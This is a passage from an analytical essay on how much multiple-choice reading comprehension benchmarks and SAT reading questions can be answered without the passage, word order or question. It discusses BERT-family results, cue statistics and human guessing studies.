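| MC500 | 31% | 30% | 78% | 30.6 |
| RACE-M | 46% | 33% | 65% | 27.5 |
| RACE-H | 67% | 51% | 83% | 13.2 |
| MCScript | 71% | 60% | 92% | 10.9 |
| MCScript2.0 | 70% | 53% | 89% | 10.3 |
| DREAM | 29% | 28% | 98% | 20.9 |

Without passages, BERT kept about 70% of its gain on the two MCScript collections and less than a third on DREAM and MCTest. The high share on MCScript is partly intended, since some of its questions ask for everyday knowledge that the story leaves out. That reason doesn't apply to RACE-H or DREAM. Both come from English exams, but the share of its gain that BERT kept was more than twice as large on RACE-H as on DREAM.

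The classifier used to select difficult distractors for MCScript2.0 scored 18 points lower on that collection than on the old one. BERT's passage-free accuracy (the share of questions it answered correctly from the question and options alone) was only 3.2 points lower, though training on both collections together may have helped it. Distractors that defeat a weak classifier can evidently still contain cues that BERT can find.

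One weakness of the share is that it depends on the full score as much as on the reduced one, and 64.7% was a modest full score for BERT-large on RACE-H. Using the 68.8% that Ran and colleagues obtained would lower the share from 67% to about 60%. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, instead subtract the accuracy without the text from the accuracy with it, and call the difference text informativity. For German test items written by people, the difference was 29 points for six human readers and 27 points for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was more accurate both with and without the text.

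Without passages, BERT lost 27.5 points on RACE-M and 20.9 on DREAM, which suggests that the passages matter more on RACE-M. But it kept 46% of its above-chance accuracy on RACE-M and only 29% on DREAM, which suggests the opposite. The two measures disagree because BERT was only 29.5 points above chance on DREAM with passages, so it had less to lose. The share is the better measure of how much of BERT's success depends on the passage, though the point drop is more useful to a teacher who wants to know how much reading the text helps.

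### A low share does not clear a dataset

A weak result without the passage may only mean that the model failed to find cues that were there. MCTest and DREAM, where BERT did worst without passages, also have the smallest training sets, and RACE-H has the largest. Training set size could therefore explain some of the gap between the datasets, but we can't determine how much from these figures.

A deeper problem, which Feng and colleagues point out, is that a cue may be visible only in the complete item. They demonstrate this with SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They made three copies of each pair, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the first sentence with the name of that label. A model given both sentences can score 100% by copying the label, without understanding anything,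 but a model given only the second sentence can't do better than guess, because the same sentence appears with all three labels.

They found a milder version of this in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the second sentence reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier could now solve about 15% of the items that had seemed to need the whole first sentence. In one item, the first sentence describes a boy smiling at the camera and the second is "The young boy is crying". Given only the word "camera" from the first sentence, the model correctly labeled the pair a contradiction. In the most similar training examples, the first sentence had people smiling at cameras and the second had them crying.

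A test without the passage can't show whether BERT chooses options by matching their words with the passage. On DREAM, a rule that picks the option with the most words from the dialogue scored 42.0%, about the same as BERT without any dialogues. DREAM's share of 29% is therefore consistent with BERT either understanding the dialogues or mostly matching words in them.

### Why the question hardly mattered on DREAM

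BERT scored 62.2% on DREAM after training without questions and 62.8% after training with them. The gap is about 12 of the 2,041 test questions, well within the range of chance.

A high score without the question shows that the items rarely need the question, but BERT may still have read the passage to answer them. A pupil given the passage about Jenny and the four endings, but not the words "Jenny stays at home because", can still choose C, because the passage says that Jenny has no job and doesn't say any of the other three things. When the distractors are false or unsupported, the pupil only has to pick the option that agrees with the text, which may take real comprehension. A high score without the question is therefore much weaker evidence of a shortcut than a high score without the passage.

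*STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) tested RoBERTa, a longer-trained relative of BERT, on OneStopQA, the paper's own dataset of multiple-choice questions about original and simplified newspaper articles. RoBERTa scored 86.0% on complete items and 68.8% without the questions. One of the three distractors in each item refers to something in the passage other than what the question asks about. It may even be true, so agreement with the passage isn't enough to identify the correct option without the question. RoBERTa chose this distractor in 3.0% of complete items and 13.3% of those without a question.

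RoBERTa, a better model than BERT, fell from 82.9% to 60.8% on RACE when the questions were removed. A better model might also lose a lot on DREAM. BERT got 37% of the complete DREAM items wrong, and those could include many of the items in which the question matters. If so, a better model would get more of them right, and would then lose more without the question.

### Removal in training, in testing, or in both

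Experimenters can withhold the passage during training, testing, or both, and the choice changes what the score measures. Withholding it during both, as Feng and colleagues describe, measures how well a model can learn to answer without it. If the passage is withheld only during testing, the score shows how well a model trained with passages performs without them. That model may do badly because it lacks information or because it was not trained on items without a passage.

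Unfamiliarity alone can greatly lower a model's score, as an experiment with photographs shows. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value. An image classifier trained on intact photographs scored 76.7% on intact ones but 0.5% on the damaged ones. The same type of classifier scored 63.5% when trained on damaged photographs, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it in that form.

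The effect can be much smaller with text. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tried both designs with BERT-large on SWAG, in which the model gets a sentence and picks the most plausible continuation from four. BERT scored 85.4% on complete items and 71.7% when they withheld the first sentence only during testing. Withholding it during training too raised the score to 74.9%, so retraining recovered only 3.2 of the 13.7 lost points.

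Retraining can also lower the score. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted all function words (such as "the" and "of") from the RACE passages, the BERT trained on normal text scored 62.0%, while the one trained on the altered text scored only 58.4%. The second training run had not converged in the time they allowed. Even a retrained model's score is therefore only a lower limit on how accurately a model could answer the reduced items.

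Si and colleagues leave it unclear whether they removed passages or questions from the training data alone or from the test set too. When describing their method, they say that the test set "is not modified". But when discussing the results, they write that BERT does well "without even reading the question or the passage", which would be true only if the test items also lacked these parts.

If the method section is right, BERT was fine-tuned without passages but tested with them, so the 51.5% on RACE-H is not a passage-free accuracy. The unfamiliar passages, about 350 words each, could have lowered its accuracy, making the score too low as an estimate of how well BERT can answer from the question and options alone. They could also have made the score too high, because BERT had already learned in pretraining which words belong together. The same doubt applies to the scores without questions.

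Other results on RACE offer a rough check. The figures for Si and colleagues in this table are averages of the RACE-M and RACE-H results, weighted by the number of test questions in each.

| Experiment on RACE | Passage in training | Passage in testing | Complete items | Reduced items | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, Sugawara and colleagues | yes | no | 68.8% | 41.0% | 37% |
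| RoBERTa-large, Berzak and colleagues | no | no | 82.9% | 47.1% | 38% |
| BERT-large, Si and colleagues | no | unclear | 67.9% | 50.5% | 60% |

The 6.1-point difference between 41.0% and 47.1% is in the direction one would expect from retraining. It doesn't measure the effect of retraining, though, because the models differ and Sugawara and colleagues used the development questions rather than the test questions.

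The 50.5% is harder to interpret. RoBERTa is much better than BERT on complete items, so one would expect it to find at least as many cues in the questions and options. Yet without passages it scored 47.3% on RACE-H, 4.2 points less than the BERT of Si and colleagues. Their BERT may have had the passages during testing and got some help from them, or different training settings may explain the gap. The published numbers are not enough to tell. The safest estimate is that models of that period could answer somewhat under half of the RACE questions without the passage, because it comes from Berzak and colleagues, whose design is clear.

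That figure is higher for later models. In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained and tested ELECTRA, another successor of BERT, without passages on an enlarged version of RACE. It scored 57.3%, compared with 85.0% with passages. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 380 RACE questions to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash without fine-tuning it. It answered 96.3% correctly with the passage and 67.4% without it, so it kept 59% of its above-chance accuracy when the passage was removed.

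### What the scores bound

Berzak and colleagues write that 22% of RoBERTa's performance on RACE "could in principle be attributed" to patterns in the questions and answers. That figure is the 22 percentage points by which RoBERTa's 47.1% exceeds chance, or 38% of the total gain over chance in its 82.9% score. "In principle" is needed because the two scores come from separately trained models.

The models with and without passages may not get the same questions right. On RACE-H, Si and colleagues report that BERT scored 64.7% with passages and, assuming their other figure really is passage-free, 51.5% without them. These scores add up to 116.2%, so both models must have been right on at least 16.2% of the questions, and could both have been right on as many as 51.5%. The model without passages therefore got right between a quarter and four fifths of the questions that the full model answered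 correctly. Si and colleagues report only totals, so the overlap could be anywhere in that range.

Berzak and colleagues also asked online participants to guess the answers to RACE questions without the passage. The participants got 39.3% right, compared with 47.1% for RoBERTa, but both guessed correctly on only 18% of the questions. That is about what one would expect if their correct guesses were independent, since 39.3% of 47.1% is 18.5%.

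Even complete overlap would not show how the full model arrived at its answers. A model that could have guessed that Jenny has no job may still have used the passage to answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) therefore treats whether a dataset contains cues and whether a model uses them as separate questions. The passage-free scores set a lower limit on how much of a RACE or MCScript score a model could get without reading, and a better guesser can always raise that limit. They do not show how much of its own score BERT got without using the passage.

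## Does answering without the passage come from flawed options or from knowledge?

Passage-free accuracy reflects both flaws in the options and knowledge of the world, and only other experiments can separate the two. In the Jenny item, a preference for options with "doesn't" would help only on tests whose writers tended to put that word in correct answers, while knowledge about jobs would help on other tests too.

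### A word that predicts the answer

The clearest case of flawed options comes from a test without passages. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT on items that each have a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is a usually unstated assumption that connects the reason with the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the distractor is that they all do. The distractor must always support the opposite claim, and adding or removing a "not" is an easy way to write one. In the best of 20 training runs, BERT-large chose the right warrant in 77% of the test items, three points below the average for untrained people.

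Niven and Kao suspected that BERT relied on single words in the warrants, so they defined three measures of how useful a word *k* is as a cue. Its applicability, α, is the number of items in which the word occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity, π, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the word is correct. Its coverage, ξ, is the share of all *n* items to which the cue applies:

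$$\pi_k = \frac{\text{applicable items in which the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k} \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

Take ten items. In three of them neither warrant contains "not", and in one both do, so the word is no help there. In the other six, only one warrant contains "not", and that warrant is correct four times. The applicability is 6, the productivity is 4/6 or 67%, and the coverage is 60%. A model that picks the warrant with "not" whenever it can, and guesses on the other four items, will get about six of the ten right. In general, the expected accuracy of such a rule with two options is

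$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2}$$

Across the whole dataset, "not" has a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, so the rule would score about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the test items, productivity is only 52% and coverage is 77%, so the rule would score about 52%. "Not" alone therefore explains hardly any of BERT's 77% accuracy. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and useful word pairs such as "will not". They found that BERT relied less on the strongest cue than simpler models did, and that it seemed to have learned when to ignore it. BERT was probably combining many weak cues, most of which nobody has listed.

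### Did the cues account for the whole score?

Niven and Kao trained BERT on items with parts removed to find out how well it could do using such cues. An item without the claim and the reason has no argument to complete.

| BERT's input | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

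Niven and Kao calculated from the best runs that the warrants alone give 71%, cues involving the reason add four points and cues involving the claim add two, for a total of 77%. They concluded that cues explain BERT's entire performance. The sum is weak evidence for this, partly because the best of many runs depends partly on luck. In the median run, adding the reason to the warrants lowered accuracy by ten points, and adding the claim lowered it by 17. BERT sometimes fails to train on a dataset this small, with its 1,210 training items, and such failures may have pulled the medians down. The two gains may also overlap, because the reason and the claim could help with the same items. It is safer to conclude that BERT kept about four fifths of its gain over chance when it had only the warrants, which holds for both the medians and the best runs.

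Their experiment with negated claims is much more convincing. They gave every test item a twin with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. For example, one twin claims that "Google is a harmful monopoly". A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant for both twins and gets exactly one of them right. After training on the original items, BERT scored 50.5% in the median run and 53.3% at best. Unlike the experiment with reduced items, this one tests a BERT trained on whole arguments, and its score is about what one would expect if it ignored the claim.

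Niven and Kao write that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which seems fair for a BERT trained on the original items. It could do nearly as well on those items without the claim, so training on them did little to teach it to use the claim. When they included negated claims in the training data, BERT did better than chance, but they attribute this to further cues in how words in the claims and warrants combine.

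### What carries over to another dataset

Knowing the habits of Chinese exam writers should help little with questions that other people wrote for another purpose, but knowledge of the world should still help. Liusie and colleagues therefore took the ELECTRA models they had trained on RACE++, the enlarged version of RACE, and tested them, without further training, on two other four-option datasets: CosmosQA, which requires common sense about a text, and ReClor, which requires graduate-level logical reasoning. For comparison, they also trained models on each of these two datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

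| Input in training and testing | RACE++ | CosmosQA, trained on RACE++ | CosmosQA, trained on CosmosQA | ReClor, trained on RACE++ | ReClor, trained on ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8 | 21.4 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 49.0 |
| Question and options | 57.3 | 54.0 | 68.5 | 34.8 | 51.8 |
| Complete items | 85.0 | 70.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 69.8 |

The model trained on only the options of RACE++ scored 21.4% on CosmosQA, slightly worse than guessing, so what it had learned about the wording of correct options did not carry over. The RACE++ model that had the questions as well scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, more than twice chance level. It must have learned, or kept from pretraining, some way of connecting questions with plausible answers that works on both datasets. Liusie and colleagues call this "world knowledge", but the experiment can't distinguish knowledge from loose associations between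 words, such as "charity" and "sick", which would also carry over.

A model trained only on CosmosQA's options scored 57.4%, so that dataset also contains cues. Given questions and options without the passage, the CosmosQA model scored 43.5 points above chance on CosmosQA, and the RACE++ model, which was not trained on CosmosQA, scored 29.0 points above. About two thirds of the passage-free gain therefore required no training on CosmosQA. The remaining third may come from cues or from practice on similar questions.

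On ReClor, by contrast, a model without the passage scored 24.0 points above chance from the options alone, and adding the question raised this by only 2.8 points. A question such as "Which of these most weakens the argument?" tells a model little without the argument. Some of ReClor's option cues must also occur in other exams, since the options-only model trained on RACE++ scored 34.0% on ReClor.

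Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, took a similar passage-free model trained on RACE++ and tested it on DREAM, the collection of exam dialogues. It scored 46.1%, compared with 86.0% for a model with the dialogues, so about a quarter of the gain over chance remained without them. This was only slightly better than BERT's passage-free score on DREAM, although the model was stronger and had trained on 100,000 questions from similar exams. That suggests BERT scored low because DREAM questions are hard to answer without the dialogue, rather than because its training set was small. However, the RACE++ model never trained on DREAM, so it could not learn any cues peculiar to that dataset.

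The same model scored exactly 50%, which is chance level, when deciding whether the speakers in 200 recorded debate speeches were for or against a proposition. The collection balances speeches for and against on each topic, so knowing about the topic doesn't help. The other model, which was given a transcript of the speech, scored 65%. The balancing works much like Niven and Kao's negated claims, because both pair the same question with material that makes opposite answers correct.

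### Professionally tested exam questions

RACE questions vary in quality. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (Liusie, Raina and colleagues, 2023) used questions from a publisher that tries out each one on native speakers and learners before using it in an exam. At least 100 candidates had answered each question. The questions range from B1 (intermediate) to C2, the highest level on the European scale. The models were again ELECTRA models trained on RACE++, so they could not have learned habits specific to the Cambridge writers.

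| Level | Questions | With passage | Without passage | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 115 | 90.4% | 50.4% | 39% |
| B2 | 222 | 73.4% | 48.6% | 49% |
| C1 | 72 | 56.9% | 51.4% | 83% |
| C2 | 39 | 64.1% | 48.7% | 61% |

About half of these questions were answerable without the passage, compared with 59.4% on RACE++. Careful pretesting evidently reduced the problem but did not remove it. Scores without the passage are almost the same at every level, while scores with it are much lower at C1 and C2. Liusie, Raina and colleagues take this as evidence that harder exams are harder because of the reading they demand, which is what an examiner would want.

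The above-chance share is highest at C1 because the model given the passage did badly there, not because the questions were noticeably easier to guess. C1 has only 72 questions and C2 only 39, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

### How many options are left?

An average doesn't tell a teacher which questions to rewrite. For that, Liusie and colleagues used the probabilities that the passage-free model assigns to the options of a single question. Their first measure starts from the entropy, *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits, and turns it into an effective number of options:

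$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \qquad N = 2^H$$

If each of the four options has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits and *N* is 4, meaning that the model has ruled out no options. If two options have 50% each and the others have 0%, *N* is 2.

One RACE++ question asks for the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. If the model gives David 1% and each of the others 33%, the entropy is about 1.65 bits and *N* is 3.1, so the question has in effect lost one distractor. Another question asks whom the charity Make-A-Wish helps, with the options sick children, serious officers, famous actors and popular singers. If the model gives "sick children" 97% and each of the others 1%, *N* is 1.2, which is close to having only one option.

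A low *N* only shows that a model is confident, and it could still be wrong. Liusie and colleagues therefore adjusted the probabilities so that the model's average confidence in its chosen option matched its accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as *N* rose, so the model's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right.

The second measure estimates how much the passage adds. It subtracts the entropy of a model that has the passage, *C*, from the entropy of one that has only the question, *Q*, and the options, *O*:

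$$I = H(Y \mid Q, O) - H(Y \mid Q, O, C)$$

Here *Y* is the predicted answer. If the passage raises the probability of Emma to 97%, the entropy falls from 1.65 to 0.24 bits, so the passage contributes about 1.4 bits out of a possible 2. For the charity question, the passage can contribute almost nothing because there was little uncertainty without it.

Liusie and colleagues call this an approximation of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. They attribute the negative values on a few questions to model errors, because mutual information can't be negative. But this holds only for the average, and a single passage can rightly make a reader less certain, for instance by contradicting what most people would expect. The passage-free model did badly on the questions with negative values, and Liusie and colleagues also suggest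 that its general knowledge conflicted with the passage.

### Can people guess the same questions?

If the passage-free model relied on subtle quirks of wording, the questions that were easy for it might not be easy for people. Liusie and colleagues gave three graduate students the 100 questions the model was most certain about and the 100 it was least certain about, in mixed order and without passages. The students got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second, while the model got 99% and 24%.

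So at the extremes, the model and the students found the same questions guessable, and the reason is fairly obvious from the questions. In one, about what Google is mainly used for, the options include "Searching for information" and "Storing reference books". In another, about what children with low self-control are more likely to do, only one of the four options describes something bad. An options-only model could learn to prefer the odd one out if that tends to be correct, though BERT and ELECTRA can't compare options directly.

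Giving students the passage raised their accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions where the passage was estimated to contribute most. On the 50 where it was estimated to contribute least, their accuracy rose by somewhat under 25 points and the model's by only three. The estimate can be low because a question is easy to guess, but also because the model remains uncertain even with the passage, so a low estimate doesn't always mean the question is flawed.

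These tests cover only the two ends of a set of 5,642 questions, and the students were much better educated than the pupils the teachers wrote the questions for. A question in the middle may still depend on a quirk that people don't notice. Berzak and colleagues found that on ordinary RACE questions, people and a model answering without the passage were right on the same questions no more often than expected by chance. The two results are compatible if a minority of RACE questions are obvious to everybody and models and people guess the rest in different ways.

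### Students without passages

Education researchers noticed the problem long before anyone tested language models. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Without the passages, scores were well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Students with higher verbal SAT scores also did better without passages, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it.

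Katz and Lautenschlager later compared the SAT with a revised version introduced in 1994. According to FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), college students without passages answered 36% of the old questions correctly and 43% of the new ones. FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardized tests, but its figures agree with the other studies. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reports another experiment, in which students again did much better than chance on two forms of the revised test. Its item analysis classified more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

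Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave questions for the revised SAT, without the passages, to students with good verbal skills at eight secondary schools and asked about their strategies. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions, and working out the main theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options together. These strategies were also more successful than the others the students reported, such as guessing from personal knowledge.

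Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 high school juniors, who answered without passages, with 10,000 students who had taken the same questions with passages in a trial. On some questions the two groups differed by as much as 21 percentage points. That maximum is small, but Powers and Wilson had chosen able students for the group without passages. If the 10,000 were more mixed in ability, as seems likely, the comparison understates how much the passages helped.

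Working out a theme from several questions is a kind of reasoning, and Powers (1995) calls the task "verbal reasoning" in his title. *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task* reanalyzed the same data and found that male and female students used similar strategies and did about equally well.

The evidence is less certain on how much students gain from the other questions about the same passage. In a 1991 study that FairTest summarizes, Katz and two colleagues mixed up the questions so that students could no longer combine information from questions on the same passage. Scores stayed above chance and were not significantly lower. But Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students without the passage guessed better when the passage had more questions. A modest benefit would fit both findings, since a small experiment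 can easily miss a modest effect.

BERT and ELECTRA can't reconstruct a theme from several questions because their input contains only one question at a time. Their scores without the passage must come from that question and the wording of its options. The SAT results therefore don't explain BERT's scores well, even though the percentages look similar.

### The dispute about the SAT

Katz and his colleagues concluded that SAT reading scores depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages. Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disagreed. They tried to predict how hard each question was for students who had the passages, using 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and Lautenschlager wrote that passage features sometimes explained more than half of the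 variation in difficulty, while question features explained little. If a more complicated passage makes its questions harder, students are presumably reading it.

The reply was that when students lack the information to answer, the distractors should attract them at least as much as the correct option does. According to Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, Katz and Lautenschlager found that students nevertheless preferred the correct option on more than 60% of the questions, compared with the roughly 20% expected if all five options were equally plausible. Sorrells and Britton also cite an estimate that a quarter of SAT questions have clues to the answer in other questions or options, which suggests that implausible distractors were the bigger problem.

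The two sides were largely measuring different things. Removing the passage shows how well students can answer without it, while the correlations with passage features suggest what students do when they have it. Both claims can be true, because a student who could guess the answer may still read the passage to check. Similarly, BERT's scores without the passage don't show whether it uses the passage when it has one.

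Freedle and Kostin's evidence also doesn't show that people understand the passage, only that it influences their answers. Many of their features describe the overlap between a passage and an option. *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, their later study of 337 listening questions from an English test for foreign students, gives the example of people choosing an option because it shares more words with the passage than the others do. Freedle and Kostin rightly treat such overlap as evidence that people attend to the passage, but a model that only matches keywords attends to the passage too.

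In their 1996 paper, Freedle and Kostin offered a different defense, arguing that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage. The more questions students had about the same passage, the better their success without it predicted their success with it. On this view, the correlation that Katz and his colleagues saw as a flaw partly reflects a skill that readers need anyway. That seems right for students who reconstruct a theme, but it doesn't justify a question that students can answer without the passage because three of the options are silly.

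Questions can be written so that people cannot answer them without the passage. For *PoTeC*, a dataset of eye movements from people reading German texts, the researchers gave their four-option questions to people online who had not seen the texts. Every group scored close to 25%, including people with expert knowledge of the subject.

### What is a fault, and what is an ability?

On RACE++, the ELECTRA model given no passage scored 32.3 points above chance. The options alone accounted for 16.8 of these points, and adding the question contributed another 15.6. The gain from the options alone is mostly due to flawed items. There is rarely a good reason to prefer one option without the passage or question, and what the model had learned from the options did not help on CosmosQA. A few options may be implausible on their own, and rejecting those takes some knowledge.

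The other half is harder to classify, because a guesser often needs both knowledge and a badly written question. For example, it takes a little knowledge to recognize that a charity helps sick children, but that knowledge is enough only because the other options are officers, actors and singers. This is still a fault in a reading test, but it differs from the one Niven and Kao found, where the words that predict the answer have nothing to do with the argument.

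Answering without the passage sometimes reflects an ability that an English exam may reasonably test. One of the questions on which ELECTRA was most certain was which word is closest in meaning to "scorched" (the answer is "burned"). A pupil who has learned the word doesn't need the passage. The students who reconstructed the theme of a missing SAT passage also had to read the questions and options closely.

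The balance between flawed options and knowledge also seems to have shifted as models improved. BERT scored about 44% on RACE with only the options and about 50% with the question as well, if those figures from Si and colleagues really are passage-free. ELECTRA did no better with only the options (41.8%), but reached 57.3% with the question. The datasets differ slightly, since RACE++ includes college exams. Still, the improvement came from relating the options to the question, where a model with more knowledge should gain. BERT gained only about six points from the question, so flawed options explain more of its passage-free score than knowledge does.

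## Does BERT need the words in order?

Removing a passage takes away both its words and their order. To separate the two, Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on passages whose words they had all shuffled. One shuffled DREAM dialogue begins "making not class. definitely If stick any dancing worth time". The question is what the man suggests the woman do, and the correct option is to continue her dancing class. The shuffled text still contains "stick", "worth" and "effort", which hint at the answer, but it no longer shows who said what, because shuffling separated the speaker labels W and M from their lines.

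Nobody could learn to read from such passages, yet BERT's scores stayed high on some datasets. Si and colleagues concluded that BERT "does not need correct syntactic information to solve the task". One way to check this is to ask how much of the passage's contribution survives the shuffling:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{score with shuffled passages} - \text{score without passages}}{\text{full score} - \text{score without passages}}$$

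| Dataset | Complete items | Shuffled passage | Shuffled question | Both shuffled | No passage | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 70.8 | 60.8 | 38.7 | 60% |
| MC500 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 62.9 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 40% |
| RACE-M | 75.6 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 48.1 | 55% |
| RACE-H | 64.7 | 56.6 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 39% |
| MCScript | 87.7 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 76.8 | 89% |
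| MCScript2.0 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 78% |
| DREAM | 62.8 | 46.8 | 50.5 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 23% |

The MCScript results support the claim that BERT doesn't need the words in order. Giving BERT the stories raises its accuracy by 10.9 points, and giving it shuffled stories raises it by 9.7. The difference is about 34 of the 2,797 test questions and could be due to chance.

RACE-H and DREAM fit the claim much less well. On RACE-H, BERT scored 64.7% with intact passages, 56.6% with shuffled passages and 51.5% with no passages, so the shuffled passages added only 5.1 of the 13.2 points that intact ones did. On DREAM, they added 4.9 of 20.9 points. With the question shuffled too, BERT scored 41.2% on DREAM, about the same as with the options alone.

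The shares are rough because each is a ratio of two small differences. If the shuffled score were one point higher, the RACE-H share would rise by almost eight points. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 89% and 23%. A more likely reason is that many questions about a dialogue depend on who said what, whereas the words of a story about taking a shower are often enough to choose between two options.

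### Shuffled training, normal test

Si and colleagues' method section implies that they altered only the training data. If so, the BERT that scored 86.5% on MCScript was tested on normal stories. Its score shows that BERT can learn the task from shuffled stories, but BERT may still use word order when it answers, because it could have learned about order in pretraining.

One result on DREAM suggests that training on shuffled text can also do harm. BERT scored 50.5% after training with shuffled questions but 62.2% after training with no questions. A shuffled question contains more information than a missing one, so a lack of information can't explain the 11.7-point difference.

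Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on shuffled text and tested it on normal text. On three of their tasks, a RoBERTa pretrained only on shuffled sentences did better than an ordinary one. They suggest that an ordinary model represents shuffled and normal sentences so differently that what it learns from one carries over poorly to the other. The same mismatch could have lowered BERT's score with shuffled DREAM passages, in which case 23% understates how much the words alone can contribute. An unlucky training run could also explain the low score, since Si and colleagues give only one score for each setting.

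### One feature at a time

Sugawara and colleagues approached the matter from the side of the questions. They listed twelve skills that reading might require and paired each with a feature of the text. For the skill of recognizing word order, for example, the feature is the order itself, and they removed it by shuffling the words. If a model *f* gives the correct answer *y* to an item *x*, and still gives it after a change σ has removed the feature, they infer that the item doesn't require the skill:

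$$f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(\sigma(x)) = y \quad \Rightarrow \quad x \text{ is solvable without the skill}$$

If even one model solves the changed item, the item can be solved without the skill. A model's failure doesn't prove that the item requires the skill, because another model might still solve it. The method gives no information about items that the model got wrong before the change.

For the main experiment, they fine-tuned BERT-large on normal RACE items and changed only the passages in the development questions. The last column shows the surviving share, calculated from their scores.

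| What remains of the RACE passage | Accuracy | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 68.8% | 100% |
| All sentences, in random order | 66.8% | 93% |
| Content words only | 62.0% | 76% |
| All words, shuffled within each sentence | 59.7% | 67% |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 52.1% | 40% |
| All words, shuffled across the passage | 51.7% | 38% |
| Function words only | 43.2% | 8% |
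| Nothing | 41.0% | 0% |

The 38% for fully shuffled passages is fairly close to the 46% given by Si and colleagues' scores for RACE-M and RACE-H together. One team shuffled the training passages and the other shuffled the test passages, so the agreement makes the estimate more credible. On RACE, unordered words seem to provide somewhat less than half of what the passage contributes.

Shuffling within sentences does much less damage because it preserves which words occurred together. In the Jenny passage, "no" and "job" would stay in the same sentence as "Jenny", so a reader could still infer that Jenny has no job. If the words were shuffled across the whole passage, the reader couldn't tell whether Jenny or Mike was the one without a job.

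Most of what BERT gains from the passage comes from the content words. Deleting the function words removes about 40% of the tokens, but BERT keeps three quarters of that gain. Sugawara and colleagues also replaced the words with codes that showed only the part of speech and whether a word had occurred before. A BERT trained on these codes scored 26.1%, barely above chance, although the word order was intact. So on RACE, word meanings help BERT a good deal even without word order, which is almost useless by itself.

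Training BERT on fully shuffled passages, as well as testing it on them, raised the score from 51.7% to 54.7%, which is still 14.1 points below the score on normal items. Because this BERT was trained to do as well as it could without word order, an ordinary BERT must be getting those points, about one question in seven, from word order in some way.

### How much follows for the questions

Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT keeps 75% of its original accuracy on fully shuffled RACE passages, and they conclude that most of the questions already solved don't necessarily require grammatical or complex reasoning. But BERT keeps 60% of its accuracy with no passage at all, so many of the questions it still answers correctly after shuffling are ones it can answer without the passage. The conclusion is still correct for those questions, since a question that doesn't need the passage doesn't need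 its word order either. It is little evidence, though, of how BERT uses a passage when it needs one.

Lucky guesses also inflate the count, because the method classifies a question as not requiring the skill when the model guesses the right answer to the altered version. This matters little when comparing datasets with the same number of answer options, but it makes the classification of any single question unreliable.

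On MCTest, the measured effect of shuffling depends on the model. Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on RACE before fine-tuning it on MCTest, and it scored 87.8% on normal items. The BERT of Si and colleagues, without the RACE training, averaged 70.8% over the two parts of MCTest. With shuffled passages, the two models scored almost the same, at 55.3% (shuffled in training and testing) and 53.5% (shuffled in training). The RACE-trained model's advantage therefore seems to lie in questions where word order helps. The comparison is loose, because one team used 320 development questions and the other 840 test questions. But it suggests that a weak model can make a dataset look less dependent on word order than it is, by failing on the questions that require it.

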